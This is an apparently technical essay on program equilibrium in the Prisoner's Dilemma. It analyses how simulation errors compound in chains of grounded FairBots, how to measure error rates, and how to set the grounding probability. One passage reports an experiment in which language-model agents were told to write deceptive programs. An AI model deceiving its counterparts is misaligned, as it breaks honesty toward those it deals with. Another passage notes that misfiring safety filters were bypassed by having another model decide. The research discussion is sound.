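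The alternating version of the game, in which players take turns, resembles a chain of simulations even more closely, because each move responds to the one immediately before it. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues calculated the payoffs of 26 simple strategies against each other in this version in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013). In their main case, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 3, and mutual defection gives both players 0. Each player moves 100 times, and every move has a 5% chance of being the opposite of the intended one. Two players who always try to cooperate score 190 each, and two tit-for-tat players score 104.5 each.

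The depth formula reproduces this number. The game has 200 moves, and since even the first can go wrong, the kth move is cooperative with probability 1/2 + 0.9^k/2. The powers of 0.9 add up to 9, so the average over 200 moves is 1/2 + 9/400, or 52.25%. Each player therefore makes 52.25 cooperative moves on average in 100 rounds. At 3 − 1 = 2 per move, the pair's average payoff is 104.5.

Two grounded FairBots that slip at the same 5% rate do better, cooperating 65.5% of the time at ε = 0.05. Their advantage comes entirely from having a shorter chain, which contains 20 runs on average. The alternating game lasts 200 moves, which is long enough for the opening cooperation to disappear.

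Repeated games can also end at random, and then the correspondence is exact. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, study games that continue after each round with a fixed probability. Their symbols are easy to confuse with those used here, because they write ε for the error rate and δ for the probability of continuing, which corresponds to 1 − ε for the grounded FairBot. Given two strategies, they build a matrix M of the probabilities of moving from one combination of actions to another, with errors included. The average frequency of each combination is then

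v = (1 − δ) v₀ (I − δM)⁻¹,

where v₀ describes the first round and I is the identity matrix. The inverse is shorthand for an infinite sum in which round k + 1 has weight (1 − δ)δ^k, the same weight that a chain of depth k has in the average over depths. If both players use tit for tat, the error rate is 0.01 and the game continues with probability 0.95, the formula gives a cooperation rate of 0.862. The agreement with two grounded FairBots is exact because errors in this formula start only in the second round, just as misreadings start only with the first simulation.

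The paper also separates the two orders of limits. If the game never ends and errors occur, the long-run frequencies are unique and independent of the first round. If the game can end, they depend on how it began. Sun and colleagues then ask how much repetition helps cooperation spread in a population whose members imitate successful neighbours. They measure this with a single indicator, where lower positive values mean more help and infinity means none. For the set of deterministic strategies that look only at the opponent's last move, which includes tit for tat, the indicator is 5 in an endless game without errors. With any error, it is infinite. These strategies can evolve in ways that a pair of fixed programs can't, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but both cases have the same kind of discontinuity at zero error.

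### Crashes as the only error

Suppose that simulations never return a wrong answer, but each one crashes with probability 0.01, and that ε is 0.05.

If the program defects after a crash, then α = 0.01 and β = 0. Each run in the chain, starting with the real one, stops with probability 0.05, meets a crash with probability 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, and otherwise depends on the next run. The real run cooperates exactly when the chain reaches a stop before a crash, which has probability 0.05/0.0595, or 84.0%.

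If the program instead cooperates after a crash, it always cooperates with a copy of itself. Changing the fallback therefore raises the probability of cooperation from 84% to 100%, and Ada has to weigh that gain against the risk of deliberate crashes.

The programs also cooperate slightly less often in the crash case than in the symmetric case, even though wrong answers are more common overall in the symmetric case. This is because an occasional false cooperation cancels out an earlier false defection. With α = β = 0.01, the programs cooperate 86.2% of the time. The difference between the two cases is about two percentage points at this ε and more than 16 at ε = 0.01.

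### Two programs with different settings

Ada and Ben need not have chosen the same ε. Writing ε_A and ε_B for their grounding probabilities, the recursion becomes a pair of equations:

p = ε_A + (1 − ε_A)(β + κq)
q = ε_B + (1 − ε_B)(β + κp).

Solving them for Ada's defection rate gives

1 − p = α(1 − ε_A)(1 + λ_B)/(1 − λ_A λ_B),

where λ_A and λ_B are the two programs' responsivenesses. Exchanging the subscripts gives Ben's rate. The next table uses δ = 0.01.

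| Ada's ε | Ben's ε | Ada cooperates | Ben cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.862 | 0.862 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.788 | 0.782 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.785 | 0.780 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.524 | 0.524 |

If Ben sets ε to 0.001, both programs cooperate less often, and by almost the same amount. Ben's program cooperates 78% of the time against Ada's but would cooperate only 52% of the time against a copy of itself, because Ada's runs make up every other level of Ben's chain and stop it for him. The pair behaves much like two programs that both use ε = 0.026, since their cooperation rates depend mainly on the chance (1 − ε_A)(1 − ε_B) that two consecutive runs both fail to stop. Because Ben can rely on Ada's higher setting to stop the chain, it makes little difference whether he uses 0.001 or 0.

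When the programs differ in reliability, it matters where the errors come from. Suppose first that they come from the programs themselves. Ben's program might ask a language model for its move and misread 1% of the replies, while Ada's never misreads. Whenever Ada's program simulates Ben's, it also simulates his program's misreading, so about half the simulations in its chain are unreliable. With ε = 0.05 for both, Ada's program cooperates 92.2% of the time and Ben's 91.8%. Ada's error-free reading removes a little under half of the defections, and she can't remove the rest by improving her own code.

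Suppose instead that the errors come from the machine a chain runs on, and that Ada's machine is perfect while Ben's is not. Every simulation in Ada's chain is then correct, including the simulated copies of Ben's program, so her real program always cooperates. Ben's cooperates 86.2% of the time. In the standard example, Ada averages 2.59 and Ben averages 3.14, whereas both would average 2.72 if both machines were faulty. A false defection raises the defecting player's payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's payoff by 3, so with these two programs the player with the better machine ends up with less.

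### Checking the formulas by simulation

The few lines of Python in *A failed solution to open-source game theory* need only small additions to include errors. In pseudocode:

```
function run(eps_self, eps_other, alpha, beta):
    if random() < eps_self:
        return C
    answer = run(eps_other, eps_self, alpha, beta)
    if answer == C and random() < alpha:
        return D
    if answer == D and random() < beta:
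        return C
    return answer

count = 0
repeat 1,000,000 times:
    if run(0.05, 0.05, 0.01, 0.01) == C:
        count = count + 1
print count / 1,000,000
```

Each call to `random()` returns a new number between 0 and 1. The function calls itself with the two grounding probabilities swapped, because the opponent's program makes the next move down the chain. The result should be 0.862, and chance will rarely shift it by more than 0.001 over a million repetitions. Calling `run(0.05, 0.001, 0.01, 0.01)` should give 0.788, and `run(0.05, 0.05, 0.01, 0)` should give 0.840.

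For small ε, the nested calls can exceed a programming language's limit. Python allows about 1,000 by default, and at ε = 0.01 about 40 chains in a million are longer. A loop avoids this problem. It draws the depth by counting how many random numbers in a row are at least ε, then starts with "cooperate" and applies the two error steps that many times. The compiler that Oesterheld suggested for error-free programs uses the same shortcut. A program that used it would avoid both the errors and the long run times, because it would run no simulations.

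The loop also makes it easy to drop an assumption, such as the independence of errors. If it draws one random number for errors per chain instead of one per level, either every simulation in the chain fails or none does. With α = 0.01, β = 0 and ε = 0.05, the programs then cooperate just over 99% of the time instead of 84%, although each simulation fails as often as before.

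## Measuring the errors and testing whether they are independent

At the same error rate, two grounded FairBots cooperate far more often if one fault affects the whole chain than if each simulation goes wrong independently. To predict how often they cooperate, Ada therefore needs to know both the error rate and whether errors in a chain tend to occur together.

### One fault that affects the whole chain

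Suppose that, with probability α, something makes every simulation in Ada's chain read "defect", and that otherwise nothing goes wrong. In the faulty case, her real program cooperates only if it stops at once, which has probability ε. Her overall chance of cooperating is

(1 − α) + αε = 1 − α(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.05 and α = 0.01 this is 0.9905, the same as the grounded FairBot's cooperation rate against CooperateBot. A stuck reading lowers the cooperation rate only in the outermost simulation, so the levels below it don't reduce the rate further.

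A fault can also reverse every reading. Suppose that, with probability δ, every run in the chain takes "cooperate" as "defect" and "defect" as "cooperate". The innermost run returns "cooperate", the run above it "defect", the next one "cooperate", and so on, so the real run defects exactly when the depth is odd. Let o be the probability of an odd depth. The depth is odd if the real run simulates and the rest of the chain has even depth, so o = (1 − ε)(1 − o), which gives o = (1 − ε)/(2 − ε). The chance of cooperation is therefore

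1 − δ(1 − ε)/(2 − ε).

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is 0.995, compared with 0.862 if the same errors occur independently. All error rates in the next table are 0.01.

| ε | Independent false defections | Stuck on "defect" | Independent symmetric errors | Every reading reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8403 | 0.9905 | 0.8623 | 0.9951 |
| 0.01 | 0.5025 | 0.9901 | 0.6678 | 0.9950 |
| 0.001 | 0.0910 | 0.9900 | 0.5238 | 0.9950 |

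The choice of ε hardly matters if one fault affects the whole chain, but a small ε ruins cooperation if errors are independent. A programmer who doesn't know which case applies is better off assuming independence, which is close to the worst case. At ε = 0.05 and α = 0.01, independent false defections produce a 16% defection rate, and the bound from the mean number of simulations limits the rate to 19% however the errors depend on each other.

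Many programs will have both kinds of error. Suppose each simulation still has a 1% false defection rate, but half of it comes from stuck chains and half from independent errors. The programs then cooperate about 91% of the time, roughly halfway between 84% and 99%.

The effect of a 99% average on the players also depends on how the fault is distributed. If it occurs at random in 1% of games, every pair of players occasionally loses cooperation. If it always affects the same pairs, 99 pairs in 100 never have a problem, but in the remaining pair Ada's program cooperates in only 5% of games, however often they play.

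### Which faults persist

An outdated copy is the clearest cause of a stuck reading. Suppose Ben fixed a bug that made his program defect against Ada's, but Ada still has the old version. Her chain of simulations always uses that version, so her real program reads "defect" unless it stops before simulating anything.

A misreading can also persist if the program reads the same text at every level. For example, a program that searches for the word "cooperate" misreads "I'll give you the 3" every time. A language model may also repeat its mistake, especially if it is set to always choose its most likely answer. Reusing a stored result has a similar effect, because one error then affects every place the program uses that result.

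Two programs that use opposite codes for their moves can reverse the reading at every level of simulation. Suppose Ada's program returns 1 for "cooperate" and 0 for "defect", Ben's does the opposite, and each reads the other's output by its own code. Each simulation then reverses the answer, even if the organiser of the game knows both codes and scores the real moves correctly.

Independent errors come from causes that arise separately in each simulation, such as a server that occasionally drops a connection or a language model that picks its words partly at random. Some causes produce errors that are only partly independent. An overloaded server, for example, drops many connections within the same minute, so a chain running then may have several failures while most chains have none.

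### Estimating the two error rates

To measure α and β, Ada needs opponents whose actions she already knows. They should run no simulations themselves, so that each trial tests a single simulation.

1. She collects programs that always cooperate with hers and programs that always defect, and checks each one by running it directly.
2. Her program simulates each of them, and she records whether it takes the answer as "cooperate" or "defect".
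3. The share of cooperating programs that it takes as defecting is her estimate of α. The share of defecting programs that it takes as cooperating is her estimate of β.

The number of trials depends on the precision she wants. To estimate a rate α to within d, with 95% confidence, she needs about

n = 1.96² · α(1 − α)/d²

independent trials. If α is about 1% and she wants it to within 0.2 percentage points, n is about 9,500. She needs as many again for β, with programs that defect. Rarer errors take more trials for the same relative precision, so fixing a rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 points takes about 96,000.

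Even 9,500 trials leave a wide range of possible cooperation rates. If α is between 0.8% and 1.2% and there is no false cooperation, two grounded FairBots with ε = 0.05 defect between 13% and 19% of the time. Even after 1,000 trials with no false defection, the upper end of the Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, is α = 0.38%. At that α, with ε = 0.01 and independent errors, the programs would defect 27% of the time.

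The trials must also be independent. Suppose Ada tests her program on 95 cooperating programs, 100 times each, for 9,500 trials in total, but it misreads each program either every time or never. Then she has only 95 independent observations, and her estimate of a 1% error rate is uncertain by about 2 percentage points instead of 0.2. Testing many different programs is better than repeating the test on a few.

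The test programs should also be as complicated as the opponents Ada expects. Her program may always read the short, fixed answer from a simulation of CooperateBot correctly but misread the output of a longer program. Opponents may also behave differently in tests. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) considers a player who sees only how an opponent's program behaves on a set of test inputs. The opponent can change what the program does on all other inputs without the player noticing. Testing therefore deters opportunism only if the program can't distinguish test inputs from those it meets in the real interaction.

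### Running chains of fixed depth

Ada can't tell from single simulations whether errors persist, because independent and persistent errors have the same effect at depth 1. She needs longer chains whose depth she can control. Cooper and colleagues treat a program's random numbers as part of its input, so she can produce a chain of depth k by supplying a sequence in which the first k numbers are above ε and the next is below it. She repeats this many times at each of several depths and counts how often the real run cooperates.

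| Depth | Independent, α = β = 0.01 | Stuck on "defect" in 1% of chains | Every reading reversed in 1% of chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.971 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 20 | 0.834 | 0.990 | 1 |
| 21 | 0.827 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 50 | 0.682 | 0.990 | 1 |

Independent errors make cooperation decline geometrically with depth towards β/(α + β). A stuck reading keeps cooperation the same at every depth, and a persistent reversal makes it alternate between odd and even depths. With timeouts, cooperation stays high until the chains become too long for the time limit, then drops suddenly.

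Ada can distinguish independent errors from a stuck reading with 100 chains of depth 20. She should see about 17 defections if errors are independent and about one if readings get stuck. This takes 2,000 simulations, far fewer than she needs to estimate α and β. Telling a stuck reading from a persistent reversal takes more chains, because both are rare. With 1,000 chains at depth 20 and 1,000 at depth 21, a stuck reading produces about ten defections at each depth, while a reversal produces none at depth 20 and about ten at depth 21.

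If the program has both kinds of error, the curve drops a little at depth 1 and then declines geometrically. Suppose 0.5% of chains get stuck on "defect" and the rest have independent false defections. If Ada extends the declining part of the curve back to depth 0, it reaches 99.5% instead of 100%. The missing 0.5% is the share of stuck chains.

It also helps to log what every simulation returned and how the run above read it, but the log can show a fault present at every level as a single error. In a chain that is stuck on "defect", the innermost run returns "cooperate" and the run above misreads this as "defect". Every later run returns "defect" and is read correctly. With depth 20 and 1% of chains stuck, Ada would count about one error in 2,000 readings and might conclude that α is 0.05%. The independent-error formula would then correctly give 99% cooperation at depth 20, but it would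 give 90% at depth 200, where the true figure is still 99%.

The position of an error can show that errors are not independent. When readings get stuck, the error is always in the innermost simulation. If errors were independent, with a rate of 1% and a depth of 20, only 5.5% of the chains that contain an error would have their first one there. Three faulty chains would all have their first error there by chance only about once in 6,000 times.

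Ada can also run the same chains with an innermost run that returns "defect". If the errors are independent, the chance of cooperation is κ^k higher when the chain starts from "cooperate" than when it starts from "defect". This difference lets her estimate the reliability κ directly from long chains and compare it with 1 − α − β from the single-simulation tests. If the two values differ, either the errors aren't independent or the rates change with depth.

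The pattern can also show which program has the fault. Suppose Ben's program always returns the opposite of what it decided, while Ada's works correctly. His program runs at every other level of her chain, so her program cooperates at depth 0, defects at depths 1 and 2, cooperates at depths 3 and 4, and so on. A pattern that repeats every four depths suggests a fault in one program, while one that repeats every two depths suggests something that affects every reading.

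### How well language models predict programs

So far, Ada's program has run its opponent, but a language model can instead read the opponent's code and predict what it will do. Experiments with such models give some idea of how large the error rates might be. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested 12 language models on 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The strategies come from the Axelrod library, a public collection of Python programs written by people. The programs average 76 lines, and 85 of them make random choices.

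Each model received a strategy's code and had to predict whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner obtained the correct answer by running the strategy. To prevent models from relying on names, they also tested versions of the code without comments or informative class names, and versions with nearly every name replaced by a random string.

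OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88.0% correct when the class names were hidden and 84.2% when nearly all names were random. DeepSeek-V3 reached 87.6% when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. The smaller models did much worse without written reasoning. Mistral Small, for example, got 40.2% right when it answered immediately and 79.7% when it reasoned first. With 239 strategies, a score of 88% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably make fewer mistakes.

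Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's accuracy figures count both kinds of mistake together, so they don't determine α and β separately. If half of the strategies cooperate throughout and a model predicts 88% correctly, then α + β = 0.24 and κ = 0.76. The table shows what two grounded FairBots with ε = 0.05 would do if their simulations had these error rates and erred independently.

| α | β | Accuracy | Probability of cooperation |
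|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0 | 88% | 18% |
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 88% | 59% |
| 0 | 0.24 | 88% | 100% |

The same accuracy is therefore compatible with either almost no cooperation or complete cooperation. The mistakes could be counted separately for cooperative and uncooperative strategies without a new experiment, because the correct answer for each strategy is already known.

The models made significantly more mistakes on strategies with random choices than on deterministic ones. Some of these may not be mistakes in the sense of α and β. A strategy that has a 10% chance of defecting in each round cooperates in all ten rounds 35% of the time. If a single run determines the correct answer, a model that correctly judges that at least one defection is more likely than not would be marked wrong in 35% of cases. But the result also suggests that errors concentrate on particular kinds of program. The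 same two programs appear repeatedly in a chain of simulations, so a program that is hard to predict at one level is likely to be hard to predict at the others.

The error rates could also be higher for programs written to mislead. In another experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the language model Kimi K2 write programs for ten successive matches, and each agent could read its opponent's previous program. They told some agents to deceive where it would help. According to a second language model that judged the code, misleading programs were rare except among these agents. Yet they didn't earn substantially more than their opponents, so their deception seems to have had limited success.

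The benchmark tests only one level of prediction. The strategy faces a player who always cooperates and simulates nobody, so the model never has to predict a program that is itself predicting another. The accuracy figures can suggest how accurate a single simulation might be, but they can't show how errors combine in a chain.

### Strategies written in plain language

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses short texts instead of code. One player, the dictator, can either share a sum of money equally or take all of it. Both players can see each other's strategies, such as "I always SHARE" or a rule to share only with players who would do the same. A language model reads both texts and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Glass ran nine strategies against each other and themselves, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 judged the resulting 81 decisions.

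He then had two other models judge the same pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. The five disputed cases were all borderline, and turned on how a strategy treats third parties or what counts as reciprocity. For example, the models disagreed about whether a strategy that shares only with "intelligent" players follows a norm of reciprocity.

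This measures only agreement, and the three models could all be wrong about the same text. But it shows that disagreements depend on which texts the models read, which bears on whether their errors are independent. Suppose models misjudged 3% of pairs. If they made these errors independently at each level of a chain, with both kinds of error equally likely, two grounded FairBots with ε = 0.05 would cooperate 73% of the time. If they judged a given pair wrongly every time, the average cooperation rate over all pairs would be at least 97%, but the programs in a misjudged pair would often fail to cooperate.

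In Glass's experiment, safety filters wrongly blocked eight of Claude Fable 5's 81 decisions as possible cybersecurity risks, and another model made those decisions instead. All eight involved a strategy called Chivalry, which treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. Only 17 of the 81 decisions involved Chivalry, so if the filters had blocked decisions at random, the chance that all eight would involve it is less than one in a million. In a chain of simulations, such failures would probably recur wherever that strategy's text appeared.

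For some pairs of strategies, it isn't clear what counts as an error. Glass's strategy Mirror shares exactly when the other player would share with it. If two copies meet, they could both share or both take, and either outcome fits the text, just as any probability of cooperation that is the same for both players solves the equations for two FairBots with ε = 0. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged Mirror against a strategy that asks how copies of its opponent would treat each other, it decided that the copies of Mirror would share, because Mirror is cooperative in spirit. Glass thinks that whoever writes such a strategy probably intends this, but it doesn't follow logically from the text. Estimating α or β for such a pair would require a correct answer, and none is known. The example also contains several steps of "what would the other player do", but one model worked through them in a single answer,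 and Glass didn't test how accuracy changes with the number of steps.

Glass also calculates that, with his payoffs, a player loses about five times as much when a misreading leads another dictator to refuse to share with them as when a misreading leads them to share unnecessarily. In the standard example of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ratio is 3. So Ada has more to gain from making her program easy for Ben's to read than from avoiding her own mistaken cooperation.

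### Acting on an uncertain belief

Duclaux and colleagues study a different kind of misjudgement, in which a program has only a probability for each of eight possible opponents. It adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is above a threshold called the caution level. Each payoff is 1 lower than in the standard example.

Duclaux and colleagues vary how much the probabilities reveal about the opponent, from nothing at transparency 0 to its exact identity at transparency 1. In between, a program may confuse its opponent with others that act similarly or, in a second version, with others that have similar code. The researchers then look for equilibria and simulate populations in which programs with higher payoffs become more common.

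Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency increases. At a caution level of 0.8, with confusion between programs that act similarly, every equilibrium leads to mutual defection when transparency is 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium exists and every simulated population reaches it. The threshold is 0.14 at a caution level of 0.5, while programs that require certainty need complete transparency to cooperate. The grounded FairBot copies a single reading, so it has no such threshold and its cooperation falls gradually as readings become less reliable.

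The misjudgements in this model are completely persistent, because a given opponent always produces the same probabilities. They also occur at only one level. For example, one of the eight programs considers each possible opponent and searches for a proof that this opponent would cooperate if it knew exactly whom it was facing. In the actual game the opponent is uncertain too and may act differently, but the program does not account for this. By contrast, an error inside a simulated grounded FairBot can change what every run above it does.

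## Choosing the grounding probability

Once Ada has estimated α and β, the only number left to choose in her program is the grounding probability ε. A higher ε shortens her chains of simulations, so fewer errors accumulate in them. But it also makes her program cooperate more often without checking what Ben's program does, which weakens Ben's reason to cooperate and increases her losses when he submits DefectBot.

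### The ceiling: Ben must still gain by cooperating

Suppose Ben's program cooperates with Ada's with probability x. Her program then reads "cooperate" with probability β + κx, so it cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)(β + κx). Ben keeps c whenever his program defects and receives b whenever hers cooperates. His average payoff is therefore

c + b[ε + (1 − ε)β] + (bλ − c)x,

where λ = (1 − ε)κ is the responsiveness of Ada's program. Ben's choice affects only the last term, which is a straight line in x. If bλ is larger than c, he does best with a program that always cooperates, and if it is smaller, with one that always defects. So cooperating pays only if

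(1 − ε)κ ≥ c/b, which means ε ≤ 1 − (c/b)/κ.

In the standard example, with both error rates at 0.01, this ceiling on ε is 0.66, compared with the limit of 2/3 that Oesterheld proves for the case without errors. The published papers on program games don't cover the case with errors. The errors lower the ceiling only slightly because Ben's incentive depends on a single simulation, the one in which Ada's real program reads his. The c and b in the condition are Ben's, so Ada needs to know how much he loses by cooperating and how much he gains when she cooperates.

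*Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies* proves an older version of the same result for repeated games. It considers a player who, on each move, matches the opponent's previous move with probability p. A rational opponent then either always cooperates or always defects, depending on whether p is above a threshold. The proof covers payoff tables whose two diagonals have the same sum, as in the standard example, where 3 + 1 = 0 + 4. The player's responsiveness is 2p − 1, so the threshold in that example is p = 2/3.

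If κ is below c/b, even ε = 0 is too high, and Ben does best to defect whatever Ada chooses. With symmetric errors, this happens when δ exceeds ½(1 − c/b), or one third in the standard example. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (Park, Nowak and Hilbe, 2022) derives the same limit for repeated games in which the players take turns and each move can go wrong. When δ is above this limit, no strategy that remembers only each player's last move can sustain cooperation in equilibrium.

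### The floor: copies must still cooperate often enough

Ada may also want her program to cooperate with a copy of itself at some minimum rate. Let D be the highest defection rate she will accept. Setting the average defection rate, α(1 − ε)/(1 − λ), to at most D and solving for ε gives

ε ≥ [α − D(α + β)]/(α + Dκ).

For 95% cooperation with both error rates at 0.01, the floor is 0.009/0.059, or 0.1525. It rises steeply as the target approaches 100%.

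| Target cooperation rate | Lowest ε | Below the ceiling of 0.66? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.074 | Yes |
| 95% | 0.153 | Yes |
| 99% | 0.495 | Yes |
| 99.5% | 0.664 | No |

Substituting the ceiling into the formula for average defection gives the lowest defection rate that is compatible with Ben's incentive:

αc/[κ(b − c)].

In the standard example this is 0.51%, so the highest cooperation rate is about 99.5%. The limit is much stricter in games where cooperation creates little surplus. If a player gives up 9 so that the other gains 10, c/b is 0.9 and the ceiling on ε falls to 0.082. The minimum ε for 95% cooperation is still 0.1525, because it doesn't depend on the payoffs. No ε satisfies both conditions, and the highest possible cooperation rate is 90.8%.

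Frequent errors can close the gap too. Suppose simulations were 88% accurate (α = β = 0.12), about the same as the best language models in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's benchmark. In the standard example, the ceiling would be 0.56, below the floor of 0.68 for 95% cooperation. Ada could reach at most 92% cooperation without giving Ben a reason to defect. To do better, she would have to lower the error rate.

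The floor assumes that errors at different levels are independent, but the ceiling doesn't. If a single fault instead turned every reading to "defect" in 1% of chains, two copies would cooperate 99% of the time even at ε = 0.05, and a target of 95% would require only enough grounding to end the chain. The ceiling would be the same in both cases, because it depends only on the outermost reading when Ben chooses between CooperateBot and DefectBot.

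### With errors, CooperateBot is a better reply

Below the ceiling, Ben's payoff rises with x until x = 1. Without errors, a copy of Ada's program reaches x = 1, so no other program earns more. With false defections, the copy falls short of x = 1. At ε = 0.05 and error rates of 0.01, it cooperates only 86.2% of the time, while CooperateBot always cooperates. Ben therefore earns 2.72 with the copy and 2.97 with CooperateBot, so two grounded FairBots are no longer an exact equilibrium.

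| ε | Ben earns with a copy | Ben earns with CooperateBot | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.34 | 2.97 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 2.72 | 2.97 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 2.85 | 2.97 | 0.13 |
| 0.30 | 2.96 | 2.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.66 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 0 |

The gain from switching is (bλ − c)(1 − p), where p is the chance that a copy cooperates. This gain shrinks as errors become rarer. At ε = 0.05, it falls from 0.25 to 0.03 if errors become ten times rarer. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for repeated games in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*. If errors are vanishingly rare, almost all the cooperative equilibrium strategies they describe remain approximate equilibria, so a player can gain only an arbitrarily small amount by deviating. False defection causes the gain from switching. If false cooperation is the only error, two copies remain an exact equilibrium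 for any ε above zero and up to the ceiling.

CooperateBot is the grounded FairBot with ε = 1, so Ben's incentive to switch to it is also an incentive to raise his own ε. A higher ε stops his chain sooner, so his program defects less often by mistake. If Ben switches to CooperateBot, Ada at first earns more too, 3.01, because his program no longer defects on hers. But CooperateBot cooperates whatever its opponent does, so Ada's best reply is DefectBot, which earns her 4. Ben's best reply to DefectBot is to defect as well.

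The same sequence can happen more slowly in a population of programmers who copy whichever program earns the most. The next table shows what the program in each row earns against the program in each column, with ε = 0.05 and error rates of 0.01.

| | Grounded FairBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded FairBot | 2.72 | 3.01 | 0.94 |
| CooperateBot | 2.97 | 3.00 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 1.18 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

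If every program starts as a grounded FairBot, CooperateBot earns more and spreads. Once fewer than about 36% of the programs are grounded FairBots and the rest are CooperateBots, DefectBot earns more than either. DefectBots then replace the CooperateBots. Grounded FairBots can recover later, because they earn more than average among DefectBots once they make up about 4% of the population.

CooperateBot can also spread by luck when there are no errors, because it and the grounded FairBot then earn exactly 3 against each other and against themselves. Park and colleagues describe such equally successful mutants as a stepping stone out of equilibrium. Errors can reduce or worsen this problem, depending on the game. In repeated games with simultaneous moves, errors can let "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one, earn strictly more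 than its cooperative rivals, and this protects it from them. For grounded FairBots below the ceiling, errors instead favour CooperateBot.

### An equilibrium exactly at the ceiling

At the ceiling, bλ equals c, and the term with x disappears from Ben's payoff. He earns 2.99 whatever program he submits, so two grounded FairBots at the ceiling are an exact equilibrium, and they cooperate 99.5% of the time. They are also the only pair of grounded FairBots that is an equilibrium when false defections occur, because Ben wants to cooperate as often as possible if Ada's ε is lower and defect as often as possible if it is higher.

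In repeated games, errors narrow the choice of equilibrium strategies in much the same way. Park and colleagues represent a strategy by its chances of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the players' last moves. Without errors, the strategies that sustain full cooperation in equilibrium fill a three-dimensional region, and with errors they shrink to a line segment. One end of the segment is generous tit for tat, which always cooperates after the opponent cooperates and forgives a defection with probability

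1 − c/[(1 − 2δ)b],

where δ is the error rate. This is the ceiling on ε, since κ = 1 − 2δ for symmetric errors. Glynatsi and colleagues also find generous tit for tat when they look for strategies that fix the opponent's payoff and sustain cooperation despite errors. It is the only such strategy that considers just the opponent's last move.

Ben earns 2.99 in this equilibrium, and he would earn the same by submitting DefectBot. Ada's payoff would then fall to 0.34, which is less than the 1 she could get by defecting herself. In a population of grounded FairBots at the ceiling, a single DefectBot earns as much as the others. Two DefectBots that can meet do better, because each earns 1 from the other, where a grounded FairBot would earn 0.34. CooperateBot is less of a threat. It also earns as much as the others against the grounded FairBot, but against other CooperateBots it earns slightly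 less than the grounded FairBot does.

Ada would also need to know the error rate exactly. If she sets ε to 0.66 because she measured an error rate of 1%, and the true rate is 2%, the ceiling is 0.653. Ben then earns 0.02 more with DefectBot than with CooperateBot, so if he maximises his payoff he will defect, which lowers Ada's payoff by more than 2.6. An ε well below the ceiling avoids this. At ε = 0.3, DefectBot earns 1.92 against Ada's program and CooperateBot earns 2.98, and Ben would gain only 0.02 by switching from a copy of Ada's program to CooperateBot. Two copies therefore aren't an exact equilibrium, but Ben's best deviation is to cooperate slightly more often.

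### Forgiving a simulated defection

Ada could also deal with false defections by forgiving some of them. Suppose her program simulates Ben's as before, but when it reads "defect", it cooperates anyway with probability g. If it reads "cooperate" with probability r, it cooperates with probability

ε + (1 − ε)[r + g(1 − r)] = ε′ + (1 − ε′)r, where ε′ = ε + (1 − ε)g.

So the forgiving program behaves exactly like the original program with a higher grounding probability. To see this another way, suppose the program tosses the coin for forgiveness before it starts the simulation. This doesn't change any program's final action. If the coin comes up "forgive", the program will cooperate whatever the simulation returns, so it can skip the simulation and cooperate immediately, which is the same as grounding.

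Forgiving simulated defections is slower than raising ε. With ε = 0.05, Ada can reach the 0.1525 needed for 95% cooperation by forgiving 10.8% of simulated defections, but her chains would still have a mean depth of 19, compared with 5.6 if she set ε to 0.1525. With ε = 0, forgiveness doesn't stop the chain, because the program has to finish a simulation before it can forgive the result.

In their interview, Filan made nearly the same observation to Oesterheld about programs that sometimes cooperate after seeing the other player fail to, and suggested folding this extra chance into the initial ε. Oesterheld answered that a program could instead be slightly more cooperative every time, in a deterministic way. This is a separate option in games with degrees of cooperation. For example, a program that decides how much to give to a charity could always give a little more than its simulated opponent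 did. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with only two actions, a program can be slightly more cooperative only by cooperating slightly more often.

Because of this equivalence, results on generosity in repeated games also apply to ε. Molander, who showed that noise ruins tit for tat, also found that some unconditional generosity repairs it and that a player can be generous without risking exploitation. *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996) reports Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 finding that tit for tat is not the strategy that finally wins in a population when moves can go wrong at random. Park and colleagues simulated strategies evolving from random mutations, with b/c = 3 and a 2% error rate. The cooperative strategies that emerged answered mutual defection by cooperating about two thirds of the time, close to the 0.65 that the formula for generous tit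 for tat gives.

Molander's claim about exploitation holds below the ceiling if exploitation means that the other player gains by defecting. But Ada loses something whenever Ben defects anyway, and her loss grows with ε.

### What grounding costs against DefectBots

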